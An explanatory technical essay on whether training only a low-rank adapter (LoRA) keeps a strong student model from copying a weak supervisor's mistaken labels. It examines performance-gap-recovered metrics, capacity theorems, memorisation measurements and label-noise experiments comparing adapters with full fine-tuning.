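# Low-rank adapters and the learning of weak-supervisor errors

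## What is a low-rank adapter, and why might it leave a supervisor's errors unlearned?

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a small set of trainable weights added to a large neural network whose original weights stay fixed. Engineers use adapters mostly to save memory and money when fine-tuning, which means training an already capable model a little further on examples of one task. The adapter's small size may also affect what the model learns from bad examples.

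Suppose developers want to train a strong language model to judge whether answers to science questions are correct, but nobody has a large set of reliable judgements. They have a weaker model judge 10,000 answers, and it gets 3,000 wrong. Training pushes the strong model to match all 10,000 judgements. The strong model could use what it learned in pretraining (the long first phase of training on general text) to judge answers correctly without learning the 3,000 mistakes, or it could learn to predict the weaker model's judgements, mistakes included. The hypothesis is that the first outcome is more likely when developers train only an adapter than when they use full fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

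### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The experimenters first fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on true labels. Its answers on new examples are the weak labels, which they use to fine-tune a larger model, the strong student. They also fine-tune a second copy of the larger model on true labels, which provides a ceiling for the student's performance. They score all three models against the true labels on the same test.

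The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 70% of test questions right and the ceiling model gets 90%. A student that gets 80% has closed 10 of the 20 points between them, for a PGR of 0.5. A student that imitates the supervisor perfectly, as it was trained to do, gets 70%, for a PGR of 0. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on open models, points out that a good PGR depends on the student not becoming too good at predicting the weak labels.

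PGR does not distinguish between errors a student copies from its supervisor and errors it makes on its own. A student with 80% accuracy on 10,000 test questions gets 2,000 wrong. All 2,000 may be copies of the supervisor's errors, or half may be new errors the student makes because it learned the task badly. An adapter could plausibly reduce copied errors while increasing new ones, and PGR would show only the net effect.

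An adapter can also raise PGR by lowering the ceiling. If the ceiling model is also trained through an adapter, and its accuracy drops from 90% to 86% as a result, the same 80% student's PGR rises to 0.63 even though its accuracy hasn't changed. A comparison between adapters and full fine-tuning therefore needs either a common ceiling or the raw accuracies. PGR is also useless when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is tiny, so EleutherAI dropped four datasets on which supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect.

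Researchers still use PGR. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Agents running on Claude then reached 0.97 in five more days. But a high PGR on one pair of models may not carry over to another. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of that study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that one of the best methods gained only half a point on a much larger production model, which was within the noise.

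### How the adapter works

A language model consists largely of weight matrices. Each matrix W takes a list of numbers x, which represents a piece of text at some stage of processing, and turns it into a new list Wx. Full fine-tuning may alter every entry of W. Hu, Shen and colleagues, in *LoRA*, proposed in 2021 to freeze W and train two thin matrices beside it. In the notation that later work has kept, the new weight matrix is

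W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The experimenter chooses r, which is called the rank. With a rank of 8, A reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to 8, and B expands those 8 back to 4,096. The adapter can therefore respond to the input along only eight directions and change the output along only eight. After training, the experimenter can add the product BA to W without changing the model's shape.

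Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so W' equals W and the student starts out identical to the base model. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each one (which determines how training changes it) contains the other as a factor. With A random, B changes first. *LoRA Without Regret*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, explains that changes to A therefore have almost no effect while B is small, and that the effective step size grows as B does.

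The factor α/r sets the scale of the update. BA is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, and dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the expected size of the first step does not depend on the rank. Thinking Machines kept α at 32 and found the early learning curves for different ranks so close that the researchers suspected a bug. Lower-rank adapters fell behind only later, at a point that depended on the rank. This matters for the hypothesis because a low rank may limit what the student learns only once the adapter runs out of capacity, and a short training run may end before then. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), however, cites experiments that favour setting α to twice the rank, since a constant α may leave a high-rank adapter using only a few of its directions.

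The saving in parameters is easy to work out for one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096:

| | Calculation | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Adapter, rank 8 | 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) | 65,536 |

The adapter has 1/256 as many parameters as the matrix, or about 0.4%. The count grows in proportion to the rank, and an adapter on this matrix would need a rank of 2,048 to have as many parameters as the matrix itself. According to Thinking Machines, putting a rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, adds about 3 million parameters in total. Rank-8 adapters would add a little over 20 million.

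The experimenter also chooses which matrices get an adapter. Language models alternate attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately and contain most of the weights. Hu and colleagues recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many later papers did the same. Thinking Machines got far better results from adapting all layers. Its attention-only adapters at rank 256 did worse than its MLP-only adapters at rank 128, although each had about a quarter of a billion parameters. Adapters of the same size can therefore differ a good deal in how well they learn, so the number of parameters only partly describes how an adapter restricts learning.

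Using the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for an adapter and for full fine-tuning could easily produce a false result in favour of the hypothesis. Thinking Machines found that adapters learn best at about ten times the learning rate that suits full fine-tuning, and He et al. found in more than 3,000 experiments that adapters are more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting. At the same rate, the adapter may copy fewer errors simply because it has learned less of everything.

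### Random and systematic errors

The 3,000 wrong judgements in the opening example could be of two very different kinds.

Random errors are wrong labels that no feature of the input predicts. Suppose a software fault flips 3,000 randomly chosen judgements. A correct answer about photosynthesis is now labelled "incorrect", and nothing in its text distinguishes it from thousands of correct answers with the right label. The student can match that label only by memorising that example.

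Systematic errors follow a rule that the student could learn and apply to new inputs. For example, if the weak supervisor rejects every answer above a certain length, however good, the student can reproduce all the wrong labels by learning that one rule. Burns and colleagues built labels of this sort by starting with correct labels and flipping those of the longest prompts until the error rate equalled that of a real weak model.

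With random flips, any new answer still has a 70% chance of getting its true label, so the true label is the best prediction of the supervisor's label. Learning the task is therefore also the best way to predict the supervisor, except on memorised examples. With the length rule, a student that has learned the rule predicts the supervisor better than one that has learned only the task, even on new answers. Training therefore rewards learning the rule, and more data would not help, since each new batch of weak labels is further evidence for it.

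In 2023, Burns and colleagues experimented with models from the GPT-4 family and found that students generalised very differently from label sets with identical error rates. When the errors were random flips, students' accuracy on the true labels often kept improving throughout training, but students picked up the prompt-length errors quickly. In an extreme version, they wrote the weak label into the prompt, which made it trivial to copy, and the average PGR fell to 0.002.

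A real weak supervisor's errors depend on the question, so they aren't purely random, but they don't all follow a single rule either. Some presumably follow shallow cues that a stronger model could detect. EleutherAI offers a Bayesian way to think about whether the student learns the supervisor's rules of thumb or the truth. The weak labels are better evidence for the rules of thumb, but the student's pretraining gives the truth a higher prior probability. On this view, an adapter would help if it gave the prior more weight relative to the labels.

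### The hypothesis, taken apart

*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) states the idea most directly, for mislabelled data in general. It argues that a low-rank update has too little capacity to memorise arbitrary wrong labels but can fit correct ones, because they share a low-dimensional structure. Applying this argument to a weak supervisor depends on several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

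The adapter has to preserve what the base model learned in pretraining. Starting the adapter at zero guarantees this only before the first training step. He and colleagues cite studies in which adapters shifted the model's word probabilities less than full fine-tuning did. Researchers often summarize this pattern as "learns less and forgets less". Measuring the model's abilities outside the trained task before and after training would test the claim.

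The adapter must also lack the capacity to fit the wrong labels. Steele proves that a rank-r update to a d by k matrix cannot fit every possible labelling of n examples once n exceeds r(d + k − r). This threshold is slightly below the adapter's parameter count, because different pairs of B and A can give the same product. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, the threshold is 65,472, well above the 10,000 labels in the opening example, and a real student would have adapters on many matrices. Steele notes that the theorem shows only that some labellings are out of reach, not that any particular set of errors is among them, and treats it as a qualitative guide for classification. The claim that an adapter lacks the capacity to fit a supervisor's errors therefore needs evidence from training runs, and it does not look safe to assume at ordinary dataset sizes.

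Steele reasons that correct labels take less of the adapter's capacity to learn than random errors, because one change to the model can serve thousands of correct labels, while each random error needs its own. A strong student may need even less capacity to learn the truth. If pretraining has already built an internal representation of whether an answer is correct, the adapter only has to connect it to the output. The argument is much weaker for systematic errors, such as those that depend on an answer's length. A language model very likely represents length too, and connecting length to the output may take no more capacity than connecting correctness.

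Even if all of this holds, the student may not end up nearer the truth. An adapter too small to copy the supervisor's errors may also be too small to learn the harder parts of the task, and the student would replace the supervisor's mistakes with its own. Limited capacity could even favour the supervisor's habits, since training tends to pick up first whatever lowers the loss fastest, and a crude rule about length may do that sooner than a subtle point of chemistry. A fair test would train one student through an adapter and another by full fine-tuning on the same weak labels, each at its own best learning rate, and count copied errors and new errors separately.

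### Few parameters can change behaviour a great deal

A low-rank update can still produce a large change in behaviour. Rank limits the number of directions in which the adapter can change a matrix, but not the size of the change. For example, multiplying every entry of B by 1,000 makes the update 1,000 times larger without changing the adapter's rank or number of parameters. In a yes-or-no task, a single direction that pushes the final score towards "no" could be enough to change every answer.

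The original experiments showed that a small adapter can greatly improve a model's performance. Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, by training only 4.7 million, or about one for every 37,000. The adapted model scored 91.7% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, which was about the same as with full fine-tuning. With no fine-tuning and only a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 40.6%.

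In 2025, Thinking Machines tested adapters in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. The company attributes this to how little information such training supplies, roughly one bit per attempt. One run supplied about 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters. In a larger experiment on harder problems, the model learned to backtrack and check its own work with both adapters and full fine-tuning. If an adapter can learn these behaviors, its size alone is no reason to think it couldn't learn a supervisor's habit of rejecting long answers.

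## How many wrong labels can a low-rank update store?

When the labels are short, such as "correct" and "incorrect", an adapter almost certainly has room for all of a weak supervisor's mistakes. The 3,000 wrong judgements in the earlier example would take up less than 1% of the capacity of a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model. This is less certain when the labels are long written answers, or when small models are trained on large datasets, where Steele saw low-rank adapters fail to fit wrong labels.

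### Counting degrees of freedom

Steele's threshold of r(d + k − r) examples comes from counting how many numbers in the update can vary independently. B and A have r(d + k) entries between them, but replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A, for any invertible r by r matrix M, leaves the product BA unchanged. M has r² entries, so the update has only r(d + k) − r² independent numbers. Each training example puts at least one condition on the update, since the output for that example has to match its target. When there are more conditions than independent numbers, most sets of target outputs can't be matched by any update.

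The argument holds if the model has to match exact numerical targets, but a classifier only has to put each example on the right side of a boundary, which is much easier. A linear classifier with 768 weights labels an example "yes" when a weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. It can match any set of target scores on 768 typical examples, but almost no set on 769. If only the sign of each score matters, it can fit all but two of the 2⁷⁶⁹ possible labellings of 769 examples, and half of all possible labellings of 1,536.

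The number of parameters in a nonlinear model may not limit which labellings it can produce. For example, a rule with one adjustable number ω might label an input x "yes" when sin(ωx) is positive. For almost any list of inputs, however long, one can choose ω to produce any labelling. A language model's output also depends on its weights in a very nonlinear way, but Steele's proof treats the adapted matrix as if it produced the labels directly.

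The sine rule needs more digits in ω as the list gets longer, but computers store each weight with a fixed number of bits, often 16. An adapter with p 16-bit weights has at most 2¹⁶ᵖ possible states, so it can't fit every labelling of more than 16p yes-or-no examples. This limit does hold for classification, but it is about 16 times higher than Steele's.

A weak supervisor's labels are also far from the worst case. Most are correct, and a strong student may agree with those before training starts. In *Memorization Capacity for Additive Fine-Tuning with Small ReLU Networks*, Sohn, Kwon and colleagues (2024) studied how large an added network must be to change N labels out of K without changing the rest. A two-layer network needs about 3N neurons, and a three-layer network needs a number proportional to √N, regardless of K. Their setting doesn't include LoRA, but the result suggests that the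 adapter size needed may depend on how many labels training has to change rather than on the size of the dataset.

In *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024) assume that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model's outputs respond linearly to the changes. They prove that, in this case, gradient descent on an adapter can do as well on the training data as full fine-tuning if the adapter's rank r is high enough that r(r + 1)/2 exceeds the number of examples times the number of outputs. Strictly, the result holds for a slightly perturbed version of the loss. For 10,000 yes-or-no labels, a rank of 141 is enough. If full fine-tuning would fit all 3,000 wrong labels, an adapter of that rank would too.

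For one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and 10,000 labels, Steele's theorem proves that an unreachable labelling exists only at rank 1, where the threshold is 8,191 labels. Jang and colleagues' theorem guarantees success from rank 141 upward. Neither theorem settles the question for ranks 2 to 140, which include most of the ranks people use.

### Counting bits

Suppose the student already answers all 10,000 questions correctly. To reproduce the weak labels, it only has to store which 3,000 of them are wrong. There are about 2^8,800 ways to choose 3,000 questions out of 10,000, so the list of mistakes contains about 8,800 bits, or 0.88 bits per question. If only 100 labels were wrong, the list would contain about 800 bits.

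Thinking Machines estimates that an adapter can store 2 bits per parameter. The figure comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained language models on synthetic facts containing a known amount of information. At that rate, the 3 million parameters of a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B could hold 6 million bits, nearly 700 times what is needed to store the list of mistakes. Even a rank-1 adapter on a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would hold about 16,000 bits, which is in theory enough for the list.

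The 2-bit figure describes whole models trained for a very long time, and estimates for such models vary. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025) estimates 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured adapters directly. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Every sequence therefore contained exactly 704 bits, and no sequence helped to predict another. If a model with a trained adapter could encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the saving had to come from memorisation. They then increased the number of sequences until the total number of memorised bits stopped rising.

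| Weights trained | Model | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.2 million parameters | 3.95 |
| Adapters on all matrices, rank 16 | 2.2 million parameters | 3.40 |
| Adapters on all matrices, rank 1 | 2.2 million parameters | 2.39 |
| MLP adapters only, rank 5 | 2.2 million parameters | 3.06 |
| Attention adapters only, rank 8 | 2.2 million parameters | 2.03 |
| MLP adapters only, rank 1 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.27 |
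| Attention adapters only, rank 3 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.53 |

These are lower bounds, because the totals were still rising slowly when training stopped. They support the 2-bit estimate for adapters on all matrices. Attention-only adapters stored much less on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, but Tan and colleagues trained that model for less time and found its attention adapters sensitive to the learning rate.

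*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in very small language models trained from scratch on random labels rather than random text. At that rate, 3 million parameters would still hold 2.4 million bits, about 270 times what the list of mistakes requires.

The student may start out confident in the correct label, and the count of 8,800 bits leaves out what the adapter needs to overcome that confidence before it can store a wrong one. Tan and colleagues saw a similar effect with random text. Their pretrained model initially needed 1,165 bits to encode a 704-bit sequence because it had been trained to predict real language, and an adapter had to undo this bias before it could store anything measurable. The effect on capacity was small for most adapters, which stored only 2 to 7% more on a model with random weights once the researchers let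 the scale of that model's outputs vary. The attention-only adapter stored 31% more. A strong student's knowledge may well slow the learning of wrong labels, but these measurements give little reason to expect it to take up much of the adapter's capacity.

An adapter with room for wrong labels won't necessarily store them in an ordinary training run. Tan and colleagues also trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters for three passes over 2,000 correct addition problems. It stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems, though it should have had room for over 4 million, presumably because correct sums leave little to memorise. In another run they planted 36 random eight-digit numbers that the model could not infer. When a number appeared once in the training set, so that the model saw it three times in all, the adapter kept 4.5 of its 26.4 bits, which is more than a yes-or-no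 label contains. But 3,000 wrong labels would probably be harder to store than these 36 numbers, because there are more of them and they contradict what the model knows.

### Long answers can fill an adapter

The calculation changes when the student learns to imitate the supervisor's written answers. Thinking Machines estimates that typical fine-tuning text contains about 1 bit of information per token. The estimate comes from the loss during the first pass through the data, which gives an upper limit on the bits needed to memorise the dataset word for word. Ten thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each would contain about 10 million bits, more than the 6 million a rank-1 adapter could store. A rank-8 adapter could store over 40 million.

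Thinking Machines tested this on Tulu 3, a collection of instructions with good responses, and on part of OpenThoughts3, a set of worked reasoning problems. It trained Llama and Qwen models for one pass through the data at ranks from 1 to 512, and tried several learning rates for each. With full fine-tuning and high-rank adapters, loss fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. Low-rank adapters fell behind this curve, and did so sooner at lower ranks, but their loss kept falling, and Thinking Machines found no level at which it stopped.

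This is good evidence that limited capacity can restrict what an adapter learns, but not that the supervisor's errors are lost first. The models saw each example only once, so the loss at each step mostly measured how well they predicted new text, and the low-rank adapters were falling behind on useful learning. Most of the information in a long answer is wording and style, and the bit count gives no reason to expect an adapter short of capacity to drop the supervisor's factual mistakes first.

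Adapters can also do worse than full fine-tuning for reasons other than capacity. On a subset of 10,000 reasoning problems, Thinking Machines found that larger training batches hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, and that raising the rank didn't help. The company suspects that a product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix. A researcher who saw an adapter fit fewer wrong labels with large batches could mistake an optimisation problem for a limit on storage.

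Where storage runs short, the effect of rank looks gradual. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, trained adapters to memorise phone-book entries and counted how many the model could repeat exactly. On Qwen3-8B, adapters given ordinary training repeated 2% of entries at rank 1, 38% at rank 4, 85% at rank 16 and 99.5% at rank 32. They also point out that a model choosing its most likely answer will always repeat an item once the item's probability passes one half. A yes-or-no answer depends only on that threshold, so a student that gives the wrong label a probability of 51% repeats the mistake in its answers, even if its loss on that example is still high.

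### The rank sweep on AG News

Steele tested the capacity theorem on AG News, a set of short news articles, each labelled with one of four topics. Steele randomly changed 0%, 20%, 40% or 60% of the labels, then trained DistilBERT, a small language model, for 50 epochs (passes through the data) with adapters at ranks 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. With no labels changed, every rank fitted more than 99% of the training labels. With more labels changed, ranks 2 and 4 stayed below 100%, while ranks 32 and 64 came close to 100% even when 40% of the labels were changed.

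The noise-free result is already a sign of memorisation at rank 2. In Steele's other experiments on this dataset, with 20% to 40% noise, accuracy on new articles was about 91%. Clean labels would presumably raise that figure, but probably not to 99%. If so, the rank-2 adapter fitted many training labels that the general pattern didn't predict.

Whether the theorem explains the failures at ranks 2 and 4 depends on how one applies it. Steele put adapters on two 768-by-768 matrices in each of DistilBERT's six layers, for a total of twelve adapters. The theorem covers a single matrix. Adding the twelve thresholds is a natural extension, though Steele doesn't prove it. The last two columns give the bit estimates for the same adapters, at 2 bits per parameter and at the 0.53 that Tan and colleagues measured for attention adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

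| Rank | Threshold, one matrix | Threshold, twelve matrices | Bits at 2 per parameter | Bits at 0.53 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,068 | 36,816 | 74,000 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 6,128 | 73,536 | 147,000 | 39,000 |
| 8 | 12,224 | 146,688 | 295,000 | 78,000 |
| 16 | 24,320 | 291,840 | 590,000 | 156,000 |
| 32 | 48,128 | 577,536 | 1,180,000 | 313,000 |
| 64 | 94,208 | 1,130,496 | 2,359,000 | 625,000 |

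*Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) introduced this version of AG News, whose full training set has 120,000 articles. Every single-matrix threshold is below that number, including the one for rank 64, even though rank 64 fitted almost everything. The twelve-matrix thresholds agree with the results, since they are below 120,000 for ranks 2 and 4 and above it for the higher ranks. But Steele interprets the theorem by comparing the threshold with the number of *wrong* labels. With 40% noise there would be 48,000 of those, so rank 4 should have been more than sufficient.

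The bit count fits the sweep fairly well. With four topics, the adapter has to store both which labels are wrong and which wrong topic each one has. At 40% noise, this takes about 1.6 bits per article, or 193,000 bits in total. Rank 8 would be enough at 2 bits per parameter. At 0.53 bits per parameter, the adapter would need rank 32, and the ranks Steele reports as successful are 32 and 64. I wouldn't put much weight on the match, because the 0.53 figure comes from a different model and the table leaves out DistilBERT's newly trained output layer.

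All these comparisons assume that Steele trained on the whole dataset, but the paper does not give the number of training examples. If Steele used a subset of 10,000 articles, even the rank-2 count for twelve matrices would be well above the number of examples, and the theorem would not help explain the results.

If Steele did use all 120,000 articles, the low-rank adapters probably lacked capacity. That still wouldn't tell us much about weak-to-strong training, because a rank-4 adapter on DistilBERT has about 0.6 parameters per article, while a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B would have 300 parameters for each of 10,000 weak labels.

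### Slow learning can look like a lack of room

The learning rate is another possible explanation. Steele used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for all the language experiments and reduced it towards zero over the run. That rate is normal for full fine-tuning of a model like DistilBERT, so it is perhaps ten times too low for an adapter. The adapters at ranks 2 and 4 may have had enough capacity to store the wrong labels but not finished learning them.

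Fifty epochs sounds like plenty of time, but memorising gets much slower as a model fills up. Song and Ye timed how long their small models took to fit random labels and compared this with the fraction f of the model's capacity that the labels occupied. The number of epochs was close to

12 × e^(11.1f)

Labels that filled a tenth of the model's capacity took about 37 epochs to learn, and labels that filled half of it took about 3,100. By this formula, 50 epochs are enough only for labels that fill about 13% of capacity. These numbers shouldn't carry over to adapters on a pretrained model, but if training time rises in a similar way, an adapter would appear full while much of its capacity was still unused.

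An older experiment suggests the same. *Memorization for Good* (2023) describes training GPT-2 with a limited number of free parameters. The model took 1,673 epochs to memorise messages of 3,000 tokens with 10,000 free parameters, and 184 epochs with 100,000. Stopping after 500 epochs would have led to the wrong conclusion that 10,000 parameters were too few.

Steele's own theory also makes the learning rate important. One of the theorems concerns the order in which an adapter learns. Articles with correct labels push the weights in similar directions, and these pushes add up. Randomly chosen wrong labels push in scattered directions and mostly cancel out. Steele models each direction as growing exponentially, and calculates when the noise, which starts out small, will have caught up with the correct pattern:

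t* = O((1 / γσᵣ) × log(1/η))

Here γ is the learning rate, η is the fraction of labels that are wrong, and σᵣ measures how strongly the correctly labelled examples agree on the weakest of the r directions available to the adapter. Before t*/2 the adapter mostly learns the correct pattern, and after 2t* it mostly learns individual wrong labels. Since t* is proportional to 1/γ, the adapter takes ten times as long to start memorising if the learning rate is ten times lower.

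In a test at rank 8 with 30% noise, the loss on correct labels fell quickly, while the loss on wrong labels stayed level for a time and then fell too. The adapter learned in the order the theorem predicts, and it did go on to memorise the wrong labels. Steele also reports that memorisation began sooner at higher ranks and takes this as further support. But the formula seems to imply the opposite, because the σ values run from largest to smallest, so a higher rank means a smaller σᵣ and a later t*. The derivation also assumes that the noise grows at the rate σᵣ. Steele defines σᵣ using only correctly labelled examples, so it is hard to see why the noise should grow at that rate.

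Even if the theorem is right about the order, the effect isn't specific to adapters. Steele presents the theorem as a formal account of a pattern that Liu and colleagues described in 2020, in which stopping training early keeps networks from memorising wrong labels. Full fine-tuning might get the same protection from a shorter run. The argument also depends on the wrong labels being random. If a supervisor rejects every long answer, its mistakes push the weights in a common direction, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the model to learn them later.

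Rerunning the sweep at rank 4 for several times as long, with ten times the learning rate, would help to separate the two explanations. If training accuracy rose towards 100%, the adapter had been learning slowly, not running out of capacity. This matters because protection that comes from slow learning disappears when someone trains for longer or chooses a better learning rate.

### Does label noise call for a lower rank?

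Steele also derives a formula for the best rank. It starts from an estimate of the error on new examples with three parts:

error = O(r^(−2a)) + O(rd/n) + O(ηrd/n)

The first part is what the adapter gets wrong because its rank is too low to express the task. It shrinks as the rank rises, and quickly if a is large, meaning that a few directions capture most of the task. The second part comes from having only n examples to learn from, and the third from fitting wrong labels. Both of these grow with the rank. The total is lowest at

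r* = O((n / (d(1 + η)))^(1/(2a+1)))

Steele concludes that people should use a lower rank when they suspect noise. The direction is right, but if the formula is correct, the effect is so small that noise is hardly a reason to change the rank. Steele puts *a* between 1 and 2 for typical tasks. With *a* = 1, going from no noise to 40% noise multiplies the best rank by (1/1.4)^(1/3), or about 0.89, which would lower it from 8 to about 7. With *a* = 2, the change is even smaller.

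The experiment doesn't really test the prediction that r* grows with n/d. Steele tried the same six ranks on AG News with 30% noise, found that a rank of about 8 was best, and described this as consistent with the prediction. But one dataset at one noise level gives a single data point, and the formula contains an unknown constant that could make it fit any rank. The derivation also holds exactly only for squared error, which classifiers don't normally use as their loss.

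### Finding wrong labels by comparing two adapters

If a higher-rank adapter memorises more wrong labels than a lower-rank one, comparing them could reveal which labels are wrong. Steele built a detector on this idea. It trains one adapter at rank 4 and another at rank 16 on the same data, then compares their losses on each training example. Both should fit a correctly labelled article. If the rank-16 adapter fits a label much better than the rank-4 adapter does, the detector flags the label as probably wrong.

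With 30% noise on AG News, the detector caught 91.1% of the wrong labels, and 91.1% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was also 91.1%. F1 was lower on film reviews (79.6%) and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs (64.9%). It also depended on the gap between the ranks. On AG News, ranks 2 and 4 gave an F1 of 75.3%, and ranks 16 and 32 gave 78.9%.

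This is some evidence that, after the same amount of training, higher-rank adapters fit more of the wrong labels. It doesn't show that the rank-4 adapter was full. Steele's explanation requires the number of wrong labels to be well above the threshold for rank 4 and well below the one for rank 16. The full training set would contain 36,000 wrong labels. The single-matrix thresholds are 6,128 for rank 4 and 24,320 for rank 16, so both adapters should have too little capacity. The twelve-matrix thresholds are 73,536 and 291,840, so both should have enough. Neither count meets Steele's condition, yet the detector still works. A difference in learning speed could produce the same result.

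A much simpler detector, using one model and no comparison of ranks, might also come close. Suppose the model has memorised nothing, classifies 91.5% of the training articles correctly, and flags every article whose label differs from its prediction. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other topics, it would catch about 97% of the wrong labels, and about 83% of its flags would be right, giving an F1 of roughly 90%. Steele's plot of the results compares the rank-comparison detector with random flagging, which scores 30%.

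Steele ran no full fine-tuning in any of these experiments and leaves that comparison to future work. The sweep and the detector compare small adapters with larger ones, so they give no direct evidence that a fully fine-tuned DistilBERT, trained on the same labels at its own best learning rate, would have memorised more of the mistakes.

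## Do adapters memorise fewer wrong labels in practice?

After the same number of passes through the data, a model trained with a low-rank adapter has usually memorised fewer wrong labels than a fully fine-tuned one. Most of the difference appears late in training, after both models have reached their best accuracy, so stopping full fine-tuning early could give much of the same protection. Large models with adapters can still memorise many wrong labels. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model with an adapter scored 97% when trained on correct labels and 65% when 40% of the labels were wrong.

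### Full fine-tuning against four smaller updates

Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, compared full fine-tuning of BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, with four methods that train far fewer parameters. Their low-rank adapters had rank 4 and covered two attention matrices in each layer, which amounted to 0.11% of the model's parameters. Bottleneck modules, which are small extra layers, amounted to 0.46%. Bias-only tuning changes only the constants added after matrix multiplications (0.08%), and prompt tuning trains 20 artificial input vectors at each layer (0.02%). They trained for 20 epochs and tried five learning rates for every method, in a range ten times higher for these four methods than for full fine-tuning. The results are therefore unlikely to be due to an adapter learning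 less simply because its learning rate was too low.

Kim and colleagues used two datasets. SST-5 contains sentences from film reviews, labelled with five grades from very negative to very positive, and BANKING77 contains bank customers' questions, labelled with 77 types. They corrupted the training labels and left the test labels correct. Symmetric noise replaces a label with any of the other classes at random, while asymmetric noise always replaces it with the next class on a fixed list. Even with 60% symmetric noise, the correct label is still the most common one within each class. In SST-5, for example, 40% of the very negative sentences keep their true label, and each of the four wrong grades gets 15%.

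For each method, they report peak accuracy, which is the highest test accuracy the model reaches during training, and average accuracy, which is the mean over the last few epochs. A model that learns the task and then memorises wrong labels has a high peak and a much lower average. The table gives the peak followed by the average, in percent.

| Noise | SST-5, full fine-tuning | SST-5, LoRA | BANKING77, full fine-tuning | BANKING77, LoRA |
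|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 20% | 51.3 → 47.0 | 52.0 → 49.5 | 88.8 → 83.4 | 89.2 → 88.3 |
| Symmetric 40% | 50.6 → 42.9 | 50.2 → 47.5 | 84.3 → 72.6 | 86.8 → 85.8 |
| Symmetric 60% | 47.9 → 35.5 | 48.2 → 46.1 | 78.2 → 58.5 | 81.9 → 77.5 |
| Asymmetric 10% | 52.5 → 49.1 | 51.9 → 51.1 | 90.8 → 87.6 | 90.1 → 88.6 |
| Asymmetric 20% | 50.8 → 46.5 | 50.5 → 47.4 | 87.3 → 79.4 | 86.9 → 83.1 |
| Asymmetric 40% | 46.1 → 37.4 | 47.2 → 41.8 | 66.9 → 54.6 | 64.5 → 61.8 |

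With correct labels, LoRA and full fine-tuning scored almost equally on both datasets. With noisy labels, LoRA's final score was always higher, by 6.2 points on average, but its peak score was only 0.3 points higher on average. On SST-5 with 60% symmetric noise, full fine-tuning lost 12.4 points after its peak and LoRA lost 2.1.

LoRA had a higher peak than full fine-tuning in five of the six symmetric conditions, but in only one of the six asymmetric ones. Most of these differences are under a point, too small to support strong conclusions. Still, they provide no evidence that an adapter produces a better model than full fine-tuning when the wrong labels follow a pattern.

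The other small updates also did better than full fine-tuning under label noise. On SST-5 with 60% symmetric noise, the final averages were 38.1% for bottleneck modules, 43.5% for bias-only tuning, 45.7% for prompt tuning and 46.1% for LoRA, and the order was the same on BANKING77. Bottleneck modules have the most trainable parameters of the four and gave the least protection, which fits the idea that capacity matters. But LoRA did slightly better than bias-only tuning and prompt tuning, which have fewer parameters, so parameter count can't be the whole explanation.

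### Do adapters prevent memorisation or delay it?

In 11 of the 12 noisy conditions, stopping full fine-tuning at its peak accuracy would have produced a more accurate model than training LoRA to the end. On SST-5 with 60% symmetric noise, full fine-tuning peaked at 47.9%, while LoRA's accuracy in its last epochs was 46.1%.

Developers who rely on a weak supervisor don't have true labels for deciding when to stop training, but held-out noisy labels are enough if the errors are random. With 60% symmetric noise on SST-5, a correct prediction matches the noisy label 40% of the time and a wrong one 15% of the time. When true accuracy falls from 47.9% to 35.5%, agreement with the noisy labels therefore falls from 27.0% to 23.9%, which would be detectable on a few thousand held-out sentences. This doesn't work for errors that follow a rule, because agreement with the supervisor keeps rising as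 the student learns the rule. An adapter may help there because its accuracy falls more slowly, so stopping at the wrong time loses less accuracy.

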